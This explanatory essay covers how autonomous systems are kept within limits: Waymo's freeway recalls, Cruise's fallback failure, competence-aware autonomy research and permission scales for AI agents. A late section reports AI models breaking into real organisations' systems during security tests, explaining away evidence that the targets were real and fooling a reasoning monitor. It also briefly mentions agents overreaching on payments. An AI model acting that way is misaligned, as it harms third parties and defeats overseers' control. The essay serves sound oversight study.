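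On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes with active construction. One passenger told The Washington Times (2026) that the car "started freaking out" as it approached a point where the lanes merged. Waymo suspended all freeway driving on 19 May, and its Safety Board decided on a recall on 8 June. The recall covered 3,871 cars, all with software that could drive on freeways without a human driver. Waymo estimated that 100% of them had the defect, as expected when a fault is in shared software rather than a badly made part.

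In the NHTSA filing, Waymo explains that its software gave too much priority to avoiding other dangers on the freeway, did not recognise the construction zone, or both. If the car recognised the closure but gave more weight to another hazard, a monitor with a firm rule against entering closed lanes could have stopped it. If the car failed to recognise the closure, such a monitor would have needed better information than the car had.

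Waymo's remedy addressed both. New software recognised construction zones better, ranked them above other freeway hazards, and slowed the car when it detected that the car might be in one. Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned construction zones in advance and to let remote assistants help more when a car entered one. It began installing the software on 16 June, began returning to freeways on 25 June, and finished installing the software by 29 June. The return seems to have been gradual, because *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (Holt, 2026) still described it as new on 29 July.

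Eight more incidents occurred in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November, involving both the fifth generation of Waymo's driving system, which the June recall had covered, and the sixth. On 6 November, Waymo updated its software to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", according to *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). Three days later, three cars drove into freeway lanes that workers had closed with cones.

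The California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that the department cited "recurring incursions" into zones where people were working, including one by three cars on US Route 101 near Burlingame. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, dates that incursion to 5 November, but KQED's account fits the 9 November incursion described in Waymo's later recall filing. If the later date is correct, the incursion happened after the latest software update.

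The DMV also cited a Waymo car's attempt to pass a police traffic break on Interstate 280. Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that in a traffic break, police cars turn on their lights and weave slowly across every lane to hold back traffic, often so that someone can clear debris or a crash ahead. The Waymo car briefly drove onto the shoulder to get past, until an officer blocked it. Hogan didn't know what a traffic break was when first encountering one, but slowed down anyway, because a police car swerving with its lights on was probably signaling drivers not to pass.

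By 17 November, Waymo had paused driverless freeway trips in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin, the only places where it had allowed them (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). It continued to test on freeways with a trained specialist in the car.

Two days later Waymo filed two recalls, each covering its whole fleet. One concerned closed freeway lanes. It had no permanent remedy, and Waymo was still keeping its cars off freeways when Rivers described the recalls on 30 November. The other concerned cars that did not always stay stopped after a signal from an officer directing traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer's directions until something temporarily blocked its view of the officer, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway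 Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Waymo had finished updating the software for this fault on 6 November, before it filed the recall.

### "Freeway" and the conditions that mattered

Waymo's own restrictions and California's order both used the road type as the limit. But the cars apparently had no general difficulty with freeways. Their failures depended on details that can change while a car is on the road:

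| Event | What the car had to recognise | Could a schedule of roadworks have listed it? |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix, April | Signs closing a ramp | Yes, the work was planned |
| Bay Area, May | Cones closing a lane | Yes, if the work was planned |
| Burlingame, November | Cones closing a lane | Yes, if the work was planned |
| Interstate 280, November | Police cars holding back traffic | No |
| Officer at a junction | A signal that still applied when the officer was out of view | No |

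The last row is a different kind of problem from the others. An officer hidden by a passing van is still in charge of the junction, but a car that responds only to what it can currently see will stop following the officer's signal. Better cameras would not fix this, because the car has to remember the signal and judge when it has expired.

Freeway restrictions are both over-inclusive and under-inclusive, like the rules that Schauer describes. They exclude long stretches of open freeway that the cars can probably handle, but they don't cover difficult situations in the city, such as an officer at a junction. California's conditions for lifting its freeway ban address competence more directly, because Waymo has to prove that its cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road hazards.

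### When the fallback does harm

Some cars will get into dangerous situations despite efforts to prevent it, so the design also has to cover what happens then. In J3016, a "minimal risk condition" is a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip can't or shouldn't continue. A fallback is the series of actions that brings the car to that state. It may be simpler than ordinary driving, but it can still go wrong.

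On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7 mph. She survived with serious injuries. When Cruise recalled 950 cars that November, it explained that the software had mistaken the collision for a side impact, and that its fallback after a side impact was to clear the lane.

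Clearing the lane is a sensible default, because other drivers can crash into a stationary car. The designers had apparently weighed that danger, but the software's wrong classification hid a much greater one. Let *r* be the chance that someone is under the car, *H* the harm done by moving it in that case, and *S* the average harm from staying in the lane. Ignoring any other harm from moving, the car should stay where it is when

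*r* × *H* > *S*

If moving would do 1,000 times as much harm as staying, the car should stay whenever *r* is above 0.1%. After any collision that might have involved a pedestrian, it should move only with very strong evidence that nobody is underneath. Cruise responded by making its cars stay still after this kind of collision.

"Always stop and stay still" would not be a safe rule either:

| Situation | Staying still | Moving out of the way |
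|---|---|---|
| A person may be under the car | Usually safer | Could drag the person |
| A tyre fails on a fast freeway | Risks a crash from behind | Usually safer |
| The car is on a railway crossing | A train could hit it | Usually safer |
| Hundreds of cars need help in a blackout, as in San Francisco | Blocks junctions | Better if there is room at the kerb |

A fallback has its own limits of competence, and it is likely to be triggered when the car has already misread the scene. In runtime assurance, engineers can prove that a backup controller brakes correctly, but this does not show that braking is the right thing to do.

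A car can also detect a hazard, at least in part, but respond too weakly. In spring 2026, Waymo recalled software that, on faster roads, might slow the car but not stop it after detecting a flooded lane that could be impassable, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026).

A regulator can remove a dangerous fallback from the road only if it learns what the fallback did. California suspended Cruise's permits on 24 October 2023. According to the California State Assembly, Cruise lost both its permit to carry passengers without a driver and its permit to test without one. The DMV said that Cruise had not initially shown its officials the footage of the car dragging the pedestrian, but Cruise disputed this.

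### The case for fixed domains

The main advantage of a fixed domain is that other people can check whether the system stays within it. A car barred from freeways can use its map to plan a route that avoids them, without having to recognise traffic cones. A regulator can check from a trip record whether the car broke the restriction. Police officers and road workers can rely on the restriction without knowing anything about the software.

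A restriction can also take effect before anyone understands the fault. Waymo stopped driving on freeways the day after the May entries, about four weeks before it began installing a remedy. After the flooding problem, it tightened its weather limits and updated its maps as an interim measure. According to NHTSA, every affected car had received the change by 20 April, while the remedy was still in development.

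California has added a more flexible version of the same idea. Under its new regulations, officials can declare a temporary zone that driverless cars must not enter during a public safety incident. Cars already inside have to leave, and the California DMV can restrict or suspend the permits of companies whose cars break the rule. Once a car has received the zone's boundary, it no longer has to infer from smoke and flashing lights that a street is closed, which it might miss. But someone has to declare the zone in time, and officers are unlikely to do that for a traffic break that lasts a few minutes.

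### The case against

A fixed domain can list only conditions that somebody has foreseen. Hogan argues that driving depends not only on rules but also on social signals, such as a wave at a stop sign or a glance between drivers, and that there are endless "what-ifs" of this kind. Companies will have to solve these "recall by recall" as they come up.

Whether that will work depends on whether a few kinds of situation cause most of the failures. Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of rare situation that a fleet can't handle, and each arises once every 10 million miles. Together they arise once every 10,000 miles, so a fleet that drives two million miles a week meets 200 of them. If the company fixes 100 kinds, the fleet still meets 180 a week. But if ten kinds account for 90% of the 200, fixing those ten leaves only 20 a week. Closed freeway lanes look like one of the common kinds, since Waymo's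 filings list at least 24 entries for them in seven months. They are therefore worth fixing, though the June remedy left much of the problem in place.

The conditions that define an operating domain are also proxies for the conditions that matter. Waymo could limit driving in bad weather, but the depth of water on a particular street determines whether a car gets stuck. Its cars still got stuck on flooded San Francisco streets in November 2026, months after it had tightened the weather limits.

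A restriction can add risk elsewhere. Self-driving cars that avoid freeways must take city streets, where they meet more pedestrians and cyclists. Whether a freeway ban makes people safer overall depends on how dangerous the replacement trips are, and the public evidence so far doesn't settle the question.

Waymo's overall safety record also matters. The company reports 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers. It reported no collisions or injuries from the 11 closed-lane incidents that autumn. By the company's figures, the freeway entries are a small part of the overall record when measured by the harm done so far.

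Neither figure shows that the entries were safe. With no collisions in 11 entries, the chance of a collision per entry could be as high as 24%, by the same reasoning as in the test of 100 closed lanes. An average can also hide a very dangerous condition that the cars seldom meet. Suppose human drivers would have 100 serious crashes over some distance and driverless cars have five. If one of those five happens in closed lanes, and closed lanes make up one mile in 100,000, then the cars crash there at 1,000 times the average human rate, even though they have 95% fewer crashes overall. The people at risk in those lanes are road workers, who get little of the benefit from safer driving elsewhere.

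A "no freeways" rule is enforceable because the car needs only a map to follow it. A "no closed lanes" rule would fit the danger better, but the car could follow it only by recognising closures, which it cannot do. A company could allow freeway trips only where road agencies supply live information about closures. This would cover planned roadworks, including those in Phoenix, but the car would still have to recognise a traffic break for itself.

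## Matching autonomy to competence and authority

Banning a self-driving car from freeways rules out clear freeways as well as those full of roadworks. *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2020) describes a more selective approach, in which a robot has a separate level of autonomy for each action in each situation. These levels change as a person responds to what the robot does.

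| Level | How the action happens | Possible response from the person |
|---|---|---|
| No autonomy | A person does it | – |
| Verified | The robot asks first | Approval or refusal |
| Supervised | The robot acts while a person watches | An override, or nothing |
| Unsupervised | The robot acts alone | – |

An ordinary planner looks for the most efficient series of actions that reaches a goal. A competence-aware system chooses each action together with a level of autonomy, such as "open this door, after asking", and considers how much of the human overseer's time this will take. It must therefore predict how the overseer will respond. For example, if a robot predicts a refusal, it also predicts that it will remain in front of the door. The planner can choose only the levels that an "autonomy profile" permits for each action in each situation.

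### Push doors and pull doors

Suppose a delivery robot can open push doors but not pull doors, and that it can tell them apart. With invented costs, going through a door costs 1, asking for approval costs 3, and having a person open the door costs 10. If the person approves with probability *p*, asking costs on average

3 + *p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 10

because after a refusal the person has to open the door. This is less than 10 when *p* is above one third. The robot estimates *p* as the number of approvals plus one, divided by the number of requests plus two, so it starts at 50%.

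| Door | Responses so far | Estimated *p* | Average cost of asking | Cheapest permitted choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either kind | None | 50% | 8.5 | Ask |
| Push | 8 approvals | 90% | 4.9 | Ask |
| Pull | 2 refusals | 25% | 10.75 | Call a person at once |

The robot now has reason to try a higher level at push doors, but a rule called gated exploration requires it to get a person's permission before trying a level that its profile doesn't allow. With permission, it opens push doors under supervision, and if nobody overrides it, it can seek permission to open them alone at a cost of 1. It stays at the lowest level at pull doors.

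Basich and colleagues recommend strict initial limits on autonomy where failure would have serious consequences, and looser limits elsewhere. They prove that the robot eventually settles on the best level of autonomy for every action, provided that the person overseeing it responds consistently, every situation keeps coming up, and the person permits each level along the way.

A system's competence here means the level of autonomy that has the lowest cost given how its particular supervisor responds. This differs from reliably meeting a standard, because a robot that opens doors perfectly would still score low if its supervisor didn't trust it. Approvals are evidence of what the supervisor believes the robot can do, and they are good evidence of what it can actually do only if the supervisor knows the robot well.

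### Results in simulation

Basich and colleagues tested the system on a simulated campus, where a robot delivered packages through doors and across roads. At first the robot had to ask or call a person at every obstacle. The table shows how it carried out its actions as it repeated the same delivery.

| How the action happened | At the start | After 25 deliveries | After 100 | After 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
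| The robot acted alone | 41.7% | 12.5% | 81.8% | 87.5% |
| The robot acted under supervision | 0% | 50.0% | 0% | 0% |
| The robot asked first | 45.8% | 12.5% | 0% | 0% |
| A person did it | 12.5% | 25.0% | 18.2% | 12.5% |

By the end, after about 275 responses, the robot used the best autonomy level in nearly every situation it could still meet on its route. Across the whole campus, the share of situations in which it used the best level stayed at about 90%, because it no longer visited most places. When the start and destination changed with each delivery, the robot used the best level almost everywhere after about 450 deliveries and 375 responses.

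In another experiment, a car had to pass an obstacle by driving into the oncoming lane. Before pulling out, it could stop and ask for approval. Once it was in the lane, waiting for an answer would have been dangerous, so it needed a person ready to take over. The car used the best level of autonomy in almost 90% of situations after fewer than 60 responses.

The researchers also restricted how far the car could generalise. Approval to edge out when an oncoming vehicle was far away did not count as approval at any other distance. By contrast, the language-model agents in the memory experiment treated a remark about minor chores as permission for large payments. The driving and delivery results come from simulations, and the researchers left trials with people and a real car for later.

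### When the robot's description omits what matters

Now suppose the delivery robot can't tell push doors from pull doors, and the campus has equal numbers of each. The person approves half of its requests, apparently at random. The average penalty for asking is 8.5, and more experience won't lower it. A robot that could tell the doors apart would incur a penalty of 1 at push doors and 10 at pull doors, or 5.5 on average.

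Basich, Svegliato and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Competence for Reliable Autonomy*, use this apparent randomness as a clue that something is missing. Their method has three steps:

1. Find a familiar situation in which the robot still can't predict the person's response with confidence.
2. Search the sensor data that the robot has been ignoring for a feature that correlates with the responses.
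3. Add the feature if it improves predictions on responses held back for testing.

For example, a person might approve half of a robot's requests to open doors. When the robot distinguishes light doors from heavy ones, it finds that the person approves every request to open a light door and refuses every request to open a heavy one.

The researchers compared this robot with the original kind on a simulated campus. Both began with information only about traffic at crossings and whether doors were open. The person's decisions also depended on visibility at the crossings, the size of the doors and whether they were push or pull. When destinations changed, the robot that could add features came to use the best level of autonomy nearly everywhere, while the other improved by only a few percent.

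On a fixed route, however, the improved robot never found that visibility was the missing feature for crossings, because it used only one crossing and its data didn't vary enough.

Inconsistent responses don't always appear when a robot's description of a situation lacks a feature it needs. If a robot learns in a building that has only push doors, the person approves every request, so the responses look consistent. The robot can earn permission to open doors alone and then move to a building with pull doors, even though its description of a door still doesn't include which way the door opens. The method also can't add a feature that the robot's sensors don't detect.

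### Splitting self-confidence into parts

A robot could also examine its own planning before it starts a task. Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations*, divide this self-assessment into five questions, an approach they call factorised machine self-confidence:

- Did the machine interpret the user's intentions correctly?
- Does its model of the world match reality?
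- Is its solver, the program that turns the model into a plan, good enough for the task?
- Is the plan likely to produce acceptable results?
- What does experience with similar tasks suggest?

They developed detailed calculations for the questions about the solver and the results, and tested them on a simulated truck that delivers doughnuts while avoiding a pursuer.

To assess the likely results, the truck simulates its plan many times and compares each outcome with a minimum acceptable score. Let *U* be the average amount by which outcomes exceed the minimum, counting failures as zero, and *L* the average amount by which they fall short, counting successes as zero. The truck's confidence in the outcome is then

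(*U* − *L*) / (*U* + *L*)

which runs from −1 to 1. If a plan is equally likely to finish 25 points above the minimum or 5 below it, *U* is 12.5, *L* is 2.5 and the result is 0.67. A plan with a 99% chance of finishing 1 point above and a 1% chance of finishing 19.8 below gets 0.67 as well. The number is therefore not a probability of success, and Israelsen and colleagues acknowledge that plans with very different risks can share it.

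The solver is assessed by comparing its results with those of a slower, trusted solver. The trusted solver takes too long to run on every task, so a model trained on 341 random road maps predicts how well the trusted solver would do. On a map with 13 junctions, solvers that looked six to ten moves ahead all did about equally well. On a map with 45 junctions, solvers that looked seven or ten moves ahead did far worse than one that looked 25 ahead. A good record on small maps would therefore have been a misleading guide to performance on the larger one, even though nothing in the truck had broken.

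The two assessments are more useful together. In one test, the truck's confidence in the outcome fell to −1 on a map it could normally handle, because the solver had not finished working out a plan. The low number was correct, but on its own it would have suggested that the map was too hard.

Both calculations assume that the truck's model of the world is accurate. Israelsen and colleagues imagine that high fuel prices lead the pursuers to wait in ambush instead of giving chase. The truck's simulations would still assume a chase and predict the same results as before. Comparing the model's predictions with real events could reveal the change, but the truck would have no events to compare before its first delivery in a new area. Israelsen and colleagues discuss ways to answer the three remaining questions but do not offer a full calculation for them.

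### Authority over a shared drive

Language-model agents often work with other people's files, money and accounts, so their limit is frequently authority rather than competence. If a manager asks an agent to clear old files from a drive that several teams share, even perfect judgement about which files are obsolete would not give the agent the right to delete another team's work.

One way to limit the agent is to decide how much the manager takes part. Such scales go back to Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels of automation for remote-controlled undersea work, according to the *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting companies' own agents by risk. It adopts the five levels that Feng and colleagues define by the user's role. On the shared drive, they might work like this:

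| Level | User's role | Clearing the drive |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The manager picks the files, and the agent deletes them on command |
| 2 | Collaborator | They divide the folders, and the manager can take over the agent's share |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans the work and asks which projects have ended |
| 4 | Approver | The agent chooses the files and asks for approval to delete them |
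| 5 | Observer | The agent deletes the files, and the manager can only read the log or switch it off |

Feng and colleagues treat the choice of an agent's tools as separate from the choice of its autonomy level. Without access to a delete command, even a level 5 agent could only list what to delete. They propose that an outside body issue certificates stating the highest level at which an agent may operate with given tools in a given environment. A developer who adds a tool or changes the environment would have to renew the certificate.

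One proposed way to determine an agent's level of autonomy is to run it without help, then increase the user's involvement until the agent meets a performance target. This measures how much help the agent needs to do the work well, but it doesn't establish whether a manager has the right to approve deleting another team's files.

*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) grades agents by what they are allowed to do. At level A0, an agent may only observe. For example, an A1 agent could propose deleting files, an A2 agent could delete them after approval, and an A3 agent could delete them on its own within set bounds, such as a single folder. An A4 agent could also delegate limited authority to other agents.

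OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, tells them to act within an agreed scope of autonomy. The scope covers which sub-goals a model may pursue, which side effects are acceptable and when it must pause for clarification or approval. For the shared drive, the manager and the agent might agree that the agent will archive files nobody has opened in three years, leave other drives alone and ask before deleting anything. OpenAI describes benefiting humanity as the company's own goal, not one it wants models to pursue autonomously. By the same reasoning, an agent that believed more free space would benefit everyone would still have to stay within the agreed scope.

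Permissions can also depend on whether an action is reversible and how much harm it could do:

| Action | Reversible? | Possible harm | Permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| List old files | Nothing changes | Low | Act alone |
| Move an unused file to the archive | Yes | Low | Act alone and keep a log |
| Move a folder that other programs use | Yes, but work may stop meanwhile | Medium | Ask the owner |
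| Delete a file permanently | No | High | Ask the owner |
| Delete records that the law says to keep | No | Very high | Never |

*Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (Shahid, Suttie and Black, 2026) gives a similar example for refunds. An agent drafts a reply to a customer and proposes a credit. A person must review the credit if it exceeds one threshold, and a second reviewer joins the decision if the first reviewer's revised amount exceeds another.

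Many low-risk actions can add up to a serious risk. If the agent is right about 99.5% of 4,000 files, it archives 20 that it should have left alone. If the owners notice 18 of these before anyone empties the archive, the company loses two files instead of 20. Archiving helps only if the files are kept long enough for the owners to find the mistakes.

These approaches can work together. The manager could act as approver, the scope could define the job, and the drive's access controls could enforce the table of permissions. The controls would block a forbidden deletion even if the agent misread the scope.

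### When the scope rests on a false assumption

An agent with a stated scope can still cause harm if that scope depends on a false assumption. In an assessment published in September 2026, Anthropic examined four such incidents, in which its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the models connected to the real internet.

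Anthropic initially reported that the models seemed to believe they were attacking simulated targets. After closer study, it concluded that they had tended to disregard or misinterpret evidence that the targets were real, and had pursued the task recklessly.

The researchers replayed parts of the most serious incident with altered evidence. Stronger signs that the systems were real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm but barely changed its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. When copies of the model were shown individual pieces of the original evidence without the earlier context, they were much more likely to read them as signs of a real system. The model could therefore recognise the warning signs, but did so less well during the task.

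In another incident, the model did recognise that its target was a real company, but assumed the company was part of the exercise. None of the prompts specified which systems were in scope. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, this model went ahead significantly less often. A clearer scope might have prevented this incident, but is less likely to have prevented the first, in which the model explained away the evidence that its instructions were wrong.

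A second model checking the first one's reasoning might not have helped. One of Anthropic's new monitors missed the most serious incident when tested on it, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that the systems were simulated. Monitors that block actions as they happen caught the behaviour reliably. Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have occurred if the tests had been isolated from the internet as intended.

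In a simulated version of the worst incident, newer models still took a severely harmful action about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for the model involved in the incident.

The shared drive could present the same problem. Suppose the agent's instructions describe the drive as a test copy, but colleagues keep saving new files there. A well-written scope would require the agent to stop and check if it saw signs that people were using the drive. The assessment suggests that some agents would find a reason to continue, so the company should also withhold permission to delete files there until someone has confirmed that the drive is a copy.

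### What NIST and the EU ask for

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists "knowledge limits" as one of four principles in its 2021 report on explainable AI, NIST IR 8312. Under this principle, a system should operate only in the conditions it was designed for and only when it has sufficient confidence in its output. Both requirements are needed because a system can be highly confident in conditions it was never designed for. The report is non-binding guidance and leaves developers to decide how much confidence is sufficient. Language-model agents that overestimate their chances of success could meet the confidence requirement by their own estimates and still fail the task.

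Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's capacities and limitations, guard against relying on it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Most of these duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them, to 2 December 2027 at the latest for listed uses such as recruitment and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

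Clearing a shared drive would not normally count as a high-risk use. For high-risk uses, such as sorting job applications, level 5 on the scale by Feng and colleagues seems hard to reconcile with Article 14, because the user can switch a level 5 agent off but can't change its decisions while it runs.

### Earned autonomy and fixed limits

An agent could start with few permissions and earn more through good work, or it could keep the same limits however well it performs. The case for earned autonomy is that developers can't measure a system's competence exactly before people use it. Basich and colleagues point out that initial tests can also overstate a system's competence, so a limit fixed at the start may be too loose as well as too strict. Unnecessary limits waste people's time, and someone who has approved hundreds of harmless requests may stop reading them.

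Companies can collect some of the evidence before an agent affects anything. Shahid and colleagues want shared workspaces to support "shadow" and "trial" modes for evaluating new agents. On the shared drive, the agent could spend a month listing the files it would archive while the owners marked its mistakes.

But a good record in familiar conditions may be weak evidence of how an agent will perform in new ones. Suppose the agent has sorted 1,000 files without an error, 990 from the marketing team and 10 from the legal team. If its future work has the same mix, the company can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 0.3%. For legal files alone, ten successes are compatible with an error rate as high as 26%. A company that looked only at the total could give the agent more autonomy and then assign it the legal team's files.

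A system may also stop receiving the kind of evidence that justified its promotion. In a competence-aware system, the person gives no feedback on unsupervised actions, so the robot cannot learn from them that the person would now object. Randomly checking a small share of these actions would help, though people would have to spend some time on it.

A record also applies to a particular version of a system, so it can become outdated when the system gets a new model or tool. Feng and colleagues also worry that a misaligned agent could gradually persuade inattentive users to approve risky actions. The approvals it collected would then reflect the users' inattention rather than its competence.

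Fixed limits make most sense for rare and irreversible harm, because a company can't safely collect enough evidence to justify removing the limits. To be 95% confident that fewer than one in 10,000 of an agent's deletions are mistakes, a company would need to see about 30,000 deletions in a row without an error. If the trial deleted real files, any mistake could cause the irreversible harm that the limit is meant to prevent.

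Some restrictions in a competence-aware system's autonomy profile can be permanent, for legal or ethical reasons, while others loosen as the system improves. On the shared drive, the agent could earn permission to archive more kinds of files without asking, one team at a time. Permanent deletion could remain up to the files' owners, because their right to decide doesn't depend on the agent's error rate.
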